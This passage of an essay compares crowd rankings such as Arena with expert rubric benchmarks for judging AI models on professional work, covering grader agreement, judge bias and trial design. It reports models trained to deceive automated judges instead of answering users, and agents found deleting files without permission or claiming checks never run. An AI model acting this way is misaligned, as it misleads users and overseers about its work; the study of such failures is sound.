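Arena now counts votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles, so some of its voters have a stake in the answers. They may be in the middle of real work when they vote, but they still decide how long to spend checking.

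### Many quick votes or a few careful ones

Careful checking takes a lot of experts' time. In 1,000 hours, lawyers could cast about 65,000 votes at MedArena's median of 55 seconds each, but only 1,000 if each comparison took an hour.

Suppose they compare output B with a complete note that mentions registered post but reads slightly less well. Everyone who notices that B lacks this instruction chooses the complete note, and everyone else chooses B. If only 20% of the hurried lawyers notice, the complete note gets 20% of the 65,000 votes, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If 90% notice when they have an hour, it gets 90% of the 1,000 votes, with a margin of about two points.

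The quick votes give a much more precise result, but they put the wrong note first, and another million votes would not correct that. If both notes mentioned registered post and differed only in tone, the lawyers would gain little from an hour's checking, and the 65,000 quick votes would be a better use of their time.

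## How rubrics and graders produce task-based scores

Given an hour, a lawyer can notice that output B leaves out registered post, but to produce a score, someone also has to choose the tasks, write the criteria, grade the outputs and combine the grades. One lawyer could do all of this for the termination note. Benchmarks usually divide the work among several people, and many use a language model to do the grading. A different decision at any stage can change which model ranks first.

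### Two weightings of one rubric

Suppose the lawyer writes four criteria for the note, and output A, for all its faults, does mention registered post. The lawyer considers two sets of weights:

| Criterion | Output A | Output B | Weighted by accuracy | Weighted by consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the company can end the contract early | Met | Met | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the notice period as 60 days | Not met | Met | 4 | 2 |
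| Tells the director to use registered post | Met | Not met | 3 | 5 |
| Fits on one page | Not met | Met | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | | | A 5, B 7 | A 7, B 5 |

The first set of weights treats a false statement about the contract as the worst mistake, so the notice period counts most and B wins. The second is based on what happens if the director acts on the note. Giving 90 days' notice keeps the company in the contract for an extra month but still ends it, while notice by email may not end it at all, so A wins.

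Both sets are defensible, and the grades are the same in each. Making the first three criteria compulsory would fail both notes without showing which is closer to usable.

### ProfBench

Nvidia's *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work goes into a published rubric. An outside company recruited 38 professionals from eight countries, who wrote 80 tasks in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Each task is something they might give a junior colleague, such as an investment memo about a fund that raises money for vaccines.

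The same person then wrote 15 to 60 criteria for the task, explained why each one mattered, and graded three models' answers yes or no on every criterion. This took 10 to 20 hours per task, and the professionals could not use language models. The result was 7,347 graded pairs of an answer and a criterion, which works out to about 31 criteria per task. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

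The authors gave each criterion a weight of 4 (critical), 3 (major), 2 (minor) or 1 (additional). The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Missing one critical criterion lowers the score as much as missing four "additional" ones. Only 3.0% of the criteria concern style, compared with 62.9% for reasoning and 34.1% for extracting information, so a report that is painful to read could lose very few points.

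Some criteria also reflect what one author had in mind. The vaccine memo earns credit for stating that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A good memo could leave this out, because the request doesn't directly ask for it.

GPT-5 scored highest in the original study, with 65.9% overall and a range from 49.3% in physics to 80.0% in consulting. Newer models have since replaced it. Wang and colleagues asked for tasks that would be difficult for the leading models of July 2025, so the scores probably understate how well models would have done on a consultant's ordinary work.

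### AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase combines a rubric with direct comparisons between models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), specialists from companies including Google and McKinsey spent months building its four simulated projects. The projects contain 91 tasks and nearly 2,000 files, including over 3,500 emails and 25,000 chat messages, some of which contradict each other. Each model being tested must produce deliverables such as financial models and board presentations.

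Each deliverable gets three kinds of grade:

- Task success is the share of pass-or-fail checks that the deliverable passes.
- Analytical quality depends on a comparison with another model's deliverable. The grader decides which is more thorough, rigorous and well supported.
- Presentation quality depends on a similar comparison of how professional the two deliverables look.

*AA Briefcase Lite*, a public example that doesn't count towards the scores, contains a check that would catch output A's kind of mistake. The task is to write a one-page overview of New Zealand's egg market. A draft in the chat messages gives one producer a market share of 15%, but an industry expert later puts it at 18%. The deliverable has to show a share between 17% and 19%, so a model that uses the old figure or averages the two fails. The check has three other conditions, including the producer's rank, and gives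 no partial credit if any of them is missed.

Artificial Analysis combines the grades for task success, analysis and presentation into an Elo score, which, like a Bradley-Terry score, predicts how often one model will beat another. The combined score can hide a difference in correctness. Suppose the three grades counted equally, and model X always beat model Y on analysis and presentation but always lost on task success. X would win two thirds of the comparisons and finish 120 points ahead, although Y got more of the facts right. A buyer who cares most about correctness should also check the pass rate.

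At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first but passed every check on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model passed more than half of the checks.

In early December, newer models led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at 1,811 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second at 1,796. Their confidence intervals overlap, and a 15-point lead means winning about 52% of comparisons. A model's settings matter much more. Opus 5.5 scored 115 points lower at its "high" setting than at "max", which means it would lose about two thirds of comparisons against the "max" setting.

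The score then makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's overall index. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives the conversion as (Elo − 500) / 2000. Sonnet's 15-point Elo lead over Opus therefore adds about 0.1 points on the 100-point index.

### Rubrics and direct comparisons

GDPval and AA-Briefcase both use pairwise comparison, as Arena does, so the dispute is about what is judged, who judges it and what it is compared with.

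Pairwise comparison may work better than a rubric for some purposes. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged outputs for 30 tasks typical of large law firms, scoring them with a rubric for some tasks and choosing between pairs for others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate.

When the lawyers compared outputs directly, they chose the one from the higher intended level 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores favored that output only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, which is little better than chance. Direct comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes versus 4.7 for rubric scoring.

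However, the outputs meant to be better were usually also longer. In a follow-up, returning lawyers judged 300 pairs in which the researchers had reversed which output was longer. If being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it, length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Without that share, the lawyers' 66.9% would fall to about 56% by this author's calculation, close to the rubric's unadjusted 54.2%. The effect of length is not necessarily all bias, because length may be part of quality in legal work, where covering more exceptions takes more words.

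The quality levels also reflect only what the researchers asked Claude to produce, so an "excellent" note might analyse the contract more deeply and still omit the delivery method. The study is good evidence that lawyers can see differences in depth that a rubric doesn't measure, but weak evidence that a two-minute comparison would catch an invalid termination notice.

### How often graders agree

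GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated judge that Patwardhan and colleagues trained agreed with them 66%. An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found similar rates. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between answers to 25 prompts in their own field, and the researchers compared their choices with an automated judge's.

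Later studies asked graders different kinds of questions. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), graders chose between two working websites built for the same request. In *LexRubric* (2026), they decided whether answers to legal tasks met individual criteria. In *MKA* (2026), from Google DeepMind, they did the same for deliverables based on files such as architectural drawings and medical scans.

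| What graders decided | Agreement between people | Automated judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Which GDPval deliverable is better | 71% | 66% |
| Which dietary advice is better | – | 68% |
| Which mental health advice is better | – | 64% |
| Which website is better | 84.6% | 70.3% (best judge) |
| Whether a legal answer meets a criterion | – | 79.4% |
| Whether an MKA deliverable meets a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |

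Graders agree most on specific questions. Two lawyers may disagree about whether note A or note B is better, as the two sets of weights show, but both will agree that A gives 90 days.

Some agreement happens by chance, particularly if most outputs pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Graders in MKA would agree 57.6% of the time by chance, and the automated judge's observed agreement was 96.2%, so its κ is (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.91. LexRubric's judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had an average κ of 0.589 with three legal experts, so experts would dispute many more of its decisions.

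Small disagreements over individual criteria can add up to large ones over the total score. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automated judge's total scores correlated at only 0.54 with human graders' scores and averaged 6.4 percentage points higher. Only 40% of the judge's scores were within ten points of the human score. But two human graders were that close only 46.7% of the time, so replacing the judge with one person would not have helped much.

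It is much easier for a model to repeat its own judgment than to match another judge's. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of criteria. Agreement between judges from different companies was lower, with a κ of 0.75 to 0.84. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found a much larger gap with two small, older models. They gave an answer the same score all three times in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases, but their scores correlated with people's at only 0.28 and 0.34. Current judges are far better, but an evaluator who reports only a judge's consistency has not shown that its verdicts are correct.

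### Telling close models apart

The effect of grading mistakes on a ranking is easy to estimate if every comparison has a right answer and graders make mistakes independently. Two graders who are each right with probability q agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82, so GDPval's 71% agreement would mean each expert is right about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, an automated judge that agrees with those experts 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time.

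Now suppose model X's output is truly better than model Y's on 55% of tasks. The experts would prefer X in

0.82 × 55% + 0.18 × 45% ≈ 53.2%

of comparisons, and the automated judge in about 52.5%. The mistakes partly cancel out, but they shrink X's lead.

Detecting a smaller lead takes more comparisons. A perfect grader would need about 380 tasks to bring the margin of error down to the size of the lead, while the experts would need more than 900 and the automated judge more than 1,500. With one comparison on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, the margin is 6.6 percentage points, which is too large to separate X from Y even with perfect grading. Using several graders per task reduces the effect of individual mistakes but doesn't make up for having few tasks.

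At these agreement rates, an automated judge can distinguish models that differ widely in quality. If one model were better than another on 80% of tasks, the judge would prefer it about 65% of the time, and roughly 50 to 100 tasks would usually be enough to show that it is better.

The calculation understates the effect of grading mistakes because it treats them as random. If the judge consistently favours long reports, adding tasks will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The calculation may also overstate the experts' errors, because two experts can disagree without either being wrong.

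### Judges that favour their own company's models

A judge may recognise and reward text in its own style. Wang and colleagues measured this on ProfBench. For each model, they took the share of criteria that the judge marked as met and subtracted the share that human graders marked as met. The result is the judge's bias for that model. The judge's bias index is its largest bias minus its smallest, so a judge with the same bias for every model scores zero.

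With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 marked OpenAI's o3 down by 0.5 points compared with human graders, but marked Grok 4 down by 5.0 and DeepSeek R1 by 5.6. This gave o3 an unearned advantage of about five points over the other two models. But GPT-4.1 nano, also from OpenAI, marked o3 down by 14.5 points and Grok 4 by only 0.7. Evaluators therefore have to measure a judge's bias, because they can't predict it from which company made the judge.

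More reasoning helped GPT-5, whose index fell from 5.1 to 1.2 at the medium setting. For ProfBench's own grading, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and varied how much it reasoned by subject and type of criterion. This setup had an index of 0.5, and grading cost $0.70. They chose it after seeing its results on the same answers, so it may be less fair to models they didn't check.

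Bias can also enter through the criteria. Wang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored more than 97% of the available marks in every category. Its reports may have been excellent, but the test could not separate their quality from their similarity to the model's own criteria and answers. *Xpertbench* (2026) warns of the same risk and tries to reduce it by giving the judge examples graded by human experts.

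AA-Briefcase uses several judges instead of one. At launch, the panel consisted of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Kira, 2026, *What is AA-Briefcase?*). A panel should reduce the effect of one company's bias, but it won't remove a preference that all three judges share.

### Judges that favour length

Graders probably share a preference for longer answers. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which automated judges preferred longer answers, scored too generously or changed their choice when the order of the answers changed.

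A detailed rubric seems to reduce the advantage of length. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on ProfBench at three levels of verbosity. Its average answer grew from 3,732 characters to 5,388 and then 7,133, while its score rose from 62.2% to 65.2% and then 66.3%. Nearly doubling the length added 4.1 points, probably in part because the longer answers covered more. The second increase in length added only 1.1 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. But ProfBench has no general deduction for padding, so a three-page answer to a request for one page loses points only if the rubric includes a length limit.

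Maia Polo and colleagues correct the judge's scores instead. Their method, Bridge, assumes that

judge's score = β × human preference + γ × features of the answer

The features might include length and tone. An evaluator collects a small set of human ratings, estimates β and γ, and uses them to predict how people would rate the other answers. In tests with six judges, including tests on Arena votes, this method brought the judges' ratings closer to human ratings.

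Unlike Arena's style control, Bridge removes only the part of the judge's length preference that human graders don't share. If both favor long answers, the correction leaves that preference in place. The choice of human ratings therefore matters a lot, because ratings from hurried voters would make the judge better at predicting those voters' choices, including their mistakes.

### Mistakes that the criteria don't cover

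A rubric can miss differences even within the topics it covers. In JudgmentBench, Claude was instructed to write outputs at different levels of quality, but about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Some of the tied outputs may have been equally good. But a criterion such as "discusses the notice period" can't separate a careful analysis from a shallow one, or a correct period from a wrong one.

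One way to reduce disagreement between graders is to make the criteria more precise. Li and colleagues gave graders a tree of specific tests for each website, covering what the user wanted, how the site looked and how it behaved. Agreement between two graders rose from 65% to 92%. With ties excluded, it rose only from 91.3% to 95.5%, so the tests apparently helped mainly by making graders agree more often on when two sites were equally good.

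Precise criteria can also reject good work. Li and colleagues found that automated judges often failed to identify when two sites did the same thing in different ways, such as when a heading was worded differently from the criterion. A lawyer's rubric could have the same problem if it required the phrase "registered post" and the note used "recorded delivery by the postal service", though the lawyer would need to check that the contract treats the two as equivalent.

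Clarifying a rubric does not guarantee better grades. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it made automated judges agree more with each other but not with people. The paper also describes dropping criteria on which judges disagree. This raised agreement with the human grades in JudgmentBench, but it might remove the criteria that need a lawyer's judgment.

Even with the same criteria, the instructions given to a judge affect how well its grades agree with human grades. *Rubricon* (2026) tested four judges on more than 3,400 of ProfBench's human grades, and its own grading prompt generally produced better agreement than ProfBench's prompt did.

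A check that doesn't depend on the rubric can catch some mistakes the rubric's author didn't foresee. Harvey's legal test includes one such check, a search for invented statements, but it wouldn't reveal an omission. For the termination note, a second lawyer could read the contract without seeing the rubric and list what the director needs to know. The first lawyer could then add any items missing from the rubric.

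### Models trained to satisfy a judge

Developers also use automated judges in training, rewarding a model for outputs that the judge rates highly. The model may then learn to produce outputs that score well even if they don't help the reader.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a controlled experiment. The researchers, from Meta and Yale, treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained other models to score well with these judges and used GPT-OSS-120B to check the results.

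When the small judge gave scores without reasoning first, its scores for the trained model kept rising, while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the same model began to fall. Giving the small judge a rubric for each prompt didn't fix this. Judges that reasoned first seemed to work much better, because the models trained with them also got high scores from GPT-OSS-120B.

But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to get high scores by deceiving the judges instead of doing what the user asked. The judges' instructions already included a rule against such outputs.

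The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, which uses GPT-4.1 as its default judge, a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time with answers that any person who had asked for a story would have rejected. It also ranked above much stronger models, including o4-mini.

This was an extreme case, and a developer who read a few of the outputs would have noticed. It would be harder to spot a model that had learned to mention every likely rubric topic without analysing any of them. Using a different judge for the final test is sensible, but the experiment shows that people also need to read some of the highest-scoring outputs.

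### What the tasks leave out

A score applies only to work that resembles the tasks. ProfBench's tasks are in English, use only text and rely on documents that anyone can find online. ProfBench could not include the confidential files that make up much of a consultant's work. Its briefs, like GDPval's, contain most of what the model needs.

AA-Briefcase is closer to office work because some requirements are scattered across emails and messages. At its launch, the stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. A test whose briefs stated every requirement would have missed much of this difficulty. Unlike an office worker, though, the model starts each task without its own earlier work, so a mistake in the first week can't affect its report in the sixth.

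Realistic tasks are expensive, which keeps samples small. Yang and colleagues used 242 hours of lawyers' time, which they valued at about $48,500, for only 30 tasks. Running Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase cost more than $31 per task, or over $2,800 for all 91. Artificial Analysis therefore runs each task only once. The 91 tasks also come from four projects, so a model that happens to suit one simulated company gains on many tasks at once.

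Cheap expert grading deserves some suspicion. The experts in LexRubric cost about $1.50 each per task, which would buy 43 seconds of work at the $125 an hour that Yang and colleagues assumed for most of their lawyers. Pay differs between countries, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a long legal answer carefully at that price.

Other benchmark makers also keep tasks private, as Cognition does with FrontierCode, so that models can't learn the answers. ProfBench's makers planned to withhold half of their tasks, and Artificial Analysis withholds all of AA-Briefcase's scored tasks. Outsiders can check some criteria in a public example like the egg market, but they can't tell from it whether the other projects are equally well made.

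### Who makes the tests

Most of the organisations that can afford to build these tests also have a commercial interest in AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia develop models. Surge AI, Scale AI and Snorkel AI sell expert labour or data to developers. Harvey sells AI for lawyers, and Cognition sells a coding agent. Harvey supplied the tasks for JudgmentBench, Snorkel AI recruited most of the lawyers, and an employee of each company co-wrote the paper.

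A developer could choose tasks that suit its own models. The headline results show little sign of this, since Anthropic's model came first in OpenAI's original GDPval study and OpenAI's came first in Nvidia's ProfBench. A company that sells expert data, by contrast, benefits when models do badly at expert work, because developers then need more of its data. Even with honest grading, it could lower scores by choosing only tasks that current models fail, though there are also good scientific reasons to choose such tasks.

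Artificial Analysis runs its own versions of tests by OpenAI, Surge AI, Harvey and Cognition. This protects buyers from a company that misreports its results, but in most cases the tasks still come from the company that made the test.

Comparing tests by different makers is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of legal work, with 41.4%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 26.8%. On AA-Briefcase, Sonnet 5.5 is first and no OpenAI model is in the top 15 entries. Both results may be right, because in DAYJOB models have to work out what a client needs and carry a legal matter through, while AA-Briefcase covers fields such as data science and corporate strategy. A law firm that relied on AA-Briefcase alone might choose Sonnet 5.5 without ever trying Astra.

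## Whether crowd rankings predict fitness for professional work

Two task-based tests can point the same law firm to different models, so a disagreement between Arena and one such test doesn't prove that Arena is wrong. The critics' argument has four steps:

1. Votes reward general appeal over a mixed set of prompts.
2. Task fitness depends partly on things that voters don't know or don't check.
3. General appeal and task fitness diverge enough to change which model a professional should choose.
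4. A crowd ranking should therefore not settle that choice.

Most of the dispute is about whether crowd rankings differ enough from performance on professional work to matter. If the models people liked best also did the best work, a buyer could rely on the votes regardless of why people voted as they did.

### What votes reward and what they miss

The mix of prompts affects the ranking, as the example of models X and Y showed. In 2025 Arena recalculated its scores so that eight occupational fields counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, 5 points ahead of the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers. On expert-level prompts, Claude led Gemini by 19 points. Both gaps are within the margins of error, but they show how easily a different mix of prompts can change which model comes first.

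Arena votes reflect knowledge as well as general appeal. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) groups standard tests into broad skills and compares models' results on each skill with their Arena scores. The correlation was 0.65 for answering questions in specialist fields such as medicine, but only 0.25 for following instructions. Failure to follow instructions was the main reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to professionals on GDPval. The 0.25 correlation is not statistically significant, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate.

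When Arena introduced its factuality ranking in July 2026, it explained that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect accuracy. Its software extracted more than 2 million checkable claims from models' answers, and search agents estimated how likely each one was to be true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena called the preference and factuality scores "largely orthogonal", or mostly unrelated.

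In ordinary chat, 87% of the claims were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would include at least one false claim. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government prompts.

By default, the factuality ranking weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. The accuracy score helps with false statements about public facts, but not with the supplier contract. Output B leaves out registered post but contains no false statements, so it would lose no marks. The check would probably also miss Output A's 90 days, because the agents only verify claims they can look up on the web.

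### The case for trusting the crowd

Arena's defenders can argue that its prompts come from real people and are always new. Developers can't train a model on prompts that haven't been written yet, whereas anyone has been able to download GDPval's 220 public tasks since 2025. Voters also judge responses to their own prompts, so nobody has to guess what they wanted.

Crowd rankings can also draw on very large samples. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text ranking contained 9.24 million votes on 427 models, an average of about 43,000 battles per model, whereas AA-Briefcase has only 91 tasks.

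The best argument for crowd rankings is that general ability should raise both crowd and task-based scores. A model that reads more carefully will probably write better chat answers and better spreadsheets. The ranking can reflect this improvement even if most voters miss it. Suppose voters compare two notes, one of which leaves out registered post. One voter in ten notices the omission and picks the complete note, while the other nine choose at random. The complete note gets 10% of the votes from those who noticed and 45% from the rest, so it wins with 55%. Over thousands of comparisons, that margin is easily enough to put the better model first.

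This works only if the other voters have no reason to prefer the faulty note. If it reads a little better and they choose it 60% of the time, the complete note gets 10% + 36% = 46% of the votes and loses. So a crowd can choose the better answer even when most voters overlook the fault, provided that faulty answers aren't also more attractive. Only a comparison of rankings can show whether that holds for professional work.

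### Arena's comparison with GDPval

In November 2025, Arena compared its ranking for expert-level prompts with OpenAI's GDPval results and reported "strong alignment". Five models appear in both lists. Arena had tested two versions of Claude Opus 4.1, with and without thinking, and didn't know which one OpenAI had used, so there are two possible comparisons:

| Model | Rank on GDPval | Rank on Arena, Claude with thinking | Rank on Arena, Claude without thinking |
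|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models. ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. With the thinking version of Claude, two models' ranks each differ by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With the other version, two models' ranks each differ by two places, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

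Five models are too few to tell "strong alignment" from coincidence. They can be ranked in 120 orders, and two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time and at least 0.6 about 17.5% of the time. The Arena order was also uncertain, because Gemini, GPT-5 and the version of Claude without thinking scored 1,465, 1,461 and 1,460, with margins of error between 12 and 17 points.

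In the comparison with the lower correlation, Arena ranks the top three models in exactly the opposite order from GDPval. The correlation is still positive because both lists put Grok 4 and GPT-4o last. If both lists also included five weaker models, ranked below these in the same order, the correlation would rise to 0.95, but a buyer choosing among the top three would still find them in opposite orders.

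Arena's later votes agree more closely with GDPval. In Arena's general text ranking of 22 November 2026, both versions of Claude Opus 4.1 are ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (86th and 92nd, against 95th), so the correlation with GDPval's order is 0.9 whichever version OpenAI tested. Adding o3 and o4-mini, which Arena tested with less reasoning than OpenAI did, gives a correlation of 0.71 for seven models. Unrelated rankings would agree this closely less than one time in 20. Arena's votes therefore seem to carry information about professional work, at least for models as far apart as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o.

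Another published comparison found moderate agreement. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks models by having an automated judge compare each one with a fixed opponent. The rankings produced with different opponents had an average Kendall's tau of 0.48 with Arena's ranking, which means the judge and the voters put about 74% of model pairs in the same order. This result is more relevant to automated judges than to office work, but it is a reason not to treat either ranking as a substitute for the other.

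### Agreement among the leading models

Buyers usually choose among the newest models, whose Arena scores are very close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) noted that the best models from four companies were within 25 points of each other in March. A model with a 25-point lead over another wins about 54% of their battles.

Five models appear at the same settings in the top 15 of both Arena's text ranking of 22 November and Artificial Analysis' AA-Briefcase ranking of early December:

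| Model and setting | Arena text | AA-Briefcase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 | 1,697 |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 | 1,659 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 1,681 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | 1,781 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | 1,669 |

This author calculates a rank correlation of zero if the models are ranked in the order Arena lists them, and about −0.3 if models with equal scores count as tied. The five models are also closer together on Arena, where the top one leads the bottom one by 10 points, an expected win rate of 51%, than on AA-Briefcase, where the gap is 122 points, or 67%.

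The same calculation is possible for Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which runs models on OpenAI's tasks with web access and other tools. It is also possible for the two task-based tests against each other:

| Rankings compared | Models in both top 15s | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arena text and AA-Briefcase | 5 | 0.0 |
| Arena text and GDPval-AA | 4 | −0.4 |
| AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA | 12 | 0.5 |

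The first two results are far too small to show that votes and professional work are unrelated, let alone opposed. Including only models in both top 15s also lowers the correlations, because it excludes the weaker models on which the rankings would agree. The third correlation is still 0.5 despite the same restriction. This gives a reasonable idea of how well two tests of office work agree about the leading models, and it isn't especially high.

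Some models rank very differently on Arena and on task-based evaluations. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Arena's text ranking and should win about 54% of battles there against Claude Fable 5.2. On GDPval-AA, Carbon is 14th, and Fable should win 64% of their comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads AA-Briefcase at its highest setting and is sixth at its second-highest. Arena has listed the sixth-place version since October, but it isn't in the top 15 of the text ranking.

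The divergence is large enough to change a buyer's choice, but the task-based rankings don't necessarily lead to the right one. They disagree with each other, since a buyer who followed GDPval-AA would pick Claude Opus 5.5 and one who followed AA-Briefcase would pick Sonnet 5.5. The critics are right that a crowd ranking should not settle the matter, but their argument applies equally to relying on a single task-based ranking.

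Arena might agree that its text ranking is not a guide to professional work, since it introduces the ranking with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Chatting is a different task from turning a folder of emails into a board presentation, and a buyer who takes the ranking as advice about office work is misreading it.

### Agent Mode between the two approaches

With Agent Mode, Arena tries to measure that other kind of job. Users bring their own work, as they do in an ordinary vote, but the score depends on what happens when a model tries to complete it, as in a task-based test. Arena assigns models at random, which should spread hard jobs and demanding users evenly among them. It can then compare each model's results with the average model's and attribute the difference to the model.

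Arena began in June 2026 with the four signals it uses now and a fifth, tool hallucination, which is when the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. Arena's list of 18 November no longer includes it. Tool hallucination is an objective fault that users may never see, so dropping it made the index slightly more dependent on their reactions.

Arena has also had to repair some of the signals. The original score for corrections measured only how often a model satisfied a user who had just corrected it. Suppose one model needs 2 corrections in 100 turns and fixes 1 of the problems, while another needs 20 and fixes 15. The original score would have been 50% for the first and 75% for the second, although the first leaves one problem unsolved and the second leaves five. Since 30 September, according to Arena's changelog, the score has covered every turn Arena can judge, so a model also gets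 credit for being right the first time.

The score for commands had a similar fault, because it left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Since October it has measured failures per command. Arena's help page still describes the older versions of both scores. Many models changed rank when the command score changed, so a buyer can't infer from a change in rank between September and November that the model itself changed.

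The results so far look more like those of a task-based test than those of a chat ranking. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) uses these signals from more than a million coding sessions. Six models appear at the same settings in both its top 15 and AA-Briefcase's, and their rank correlation is 0.77. For the five models that the Coding Index shares with the top 15 of Arena's text ranking, the correlation is 0.1. These samples are tiny too, and five of the six models in the first comparison are Claude models. The Coding Index and AA-Briefcase also rank their top three in opposite orders.

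Crowd rankings agree more closely with task-based rankings when the votes are limited to the subject being tested. On the same day, the Coding Index and Arena's vote ranking for software and IT prompts shared five models in their top 15s, with a correlation of 0.6. These weren't the same five models as in the text comparison, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Coding Index by 107 points but isn't in Arena's software top 15.

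On task completion alone, Fable 5.2 is second with 1,338 points, just behind Sonnet 5.5 with 1,346. Fable 5.2's large overall lead therefore comes from the other three signals. A buyer who cares mainly about whether users accept the finished work would see little difference between the two models.

Agent Mode also covers only some kinds of professional work. Users can upload PDFs, images, text and several code formats, but Arena doesn't list Word documents or Excel workbooks among the accepted files, so a lawyer would have to convert a draft contract before uploading it. Since October, users have been able to connect Gmail and Google Drive instead, but few law firms are likely to allow this for client files.

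The separate Alignment Index comes closer to testing domain constraints. It measures how often an agent does something the user didn't authorise, attributes to the user something the evidence contradicts, or presents unfinished work as complete. For the index's first version, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that some agents deleted files without permission or claimed checks they never made. The session record can show such failures even when the user misses them. They don't affect the main index, so a buyer who reads only that index won't see them.

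### A trial on the buyer's own briefs

Mercor, a company that makes expert-graded tests of professional work, suggests using Arena to narrow the field and then testing the finalists on professional tasks. Mercor stands to gain from the second step, and its account of Arena's coding votes leaves out Agent Mode, where the code does run. Still, the order is sensible, and buyers can also test the finalists on their own work.

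A firm should draw its shortlist from more than one kind of ranking, because Arena's top five for chat omits Sonnet 5.5 and AA-Briefcase's top 15 omits Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon may deserve a place because of its price. In the Coding Index, its median task costs $2.17 and takes 17 minutes, while Fable 5.2's costs $33.11 and takes an hour. The firm should also remove any model it can't use with confidential documents.

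With two finalists, the trial could work like this:

1. Draw 50 recent jobs at random from the files, with every document that the person doing the job had. Choosing the most interesting ones would make the trial harder than the firm's normal work.
2. Before anyone sees an output, have the person who requested each job write down what it must contain and which mistakes would make it unacceptable.
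3. Run both models on every job, at the settings that the firm would pay for.
4. Remove the models' names and shuffle the order of the two outputs.
5. Ask somebody who normally approves such work to check each output against the documents, mark it acceptable or unacceptable, estimate the repair time and only then say which is better.

Hiding model names from reviewers matters because people have loyalties to particular tools. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly recruited through technology forums. Those whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who had switched to it from a competitor. The two groups may have wanted different things, but a firm should still hide the names from its reviewers.

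An automated judge would save time but may also be biased. Arena found that language models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them, so neither finalist should grade the trial. A human reviewer would need about 17 hours to judge all 50 comparisons at 20 minutes each.

### What 50 comparisons can show

Suppose model X wins 30 of the 50 comparisons, or 60%. The margin of error is

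1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 13.6 percentage points

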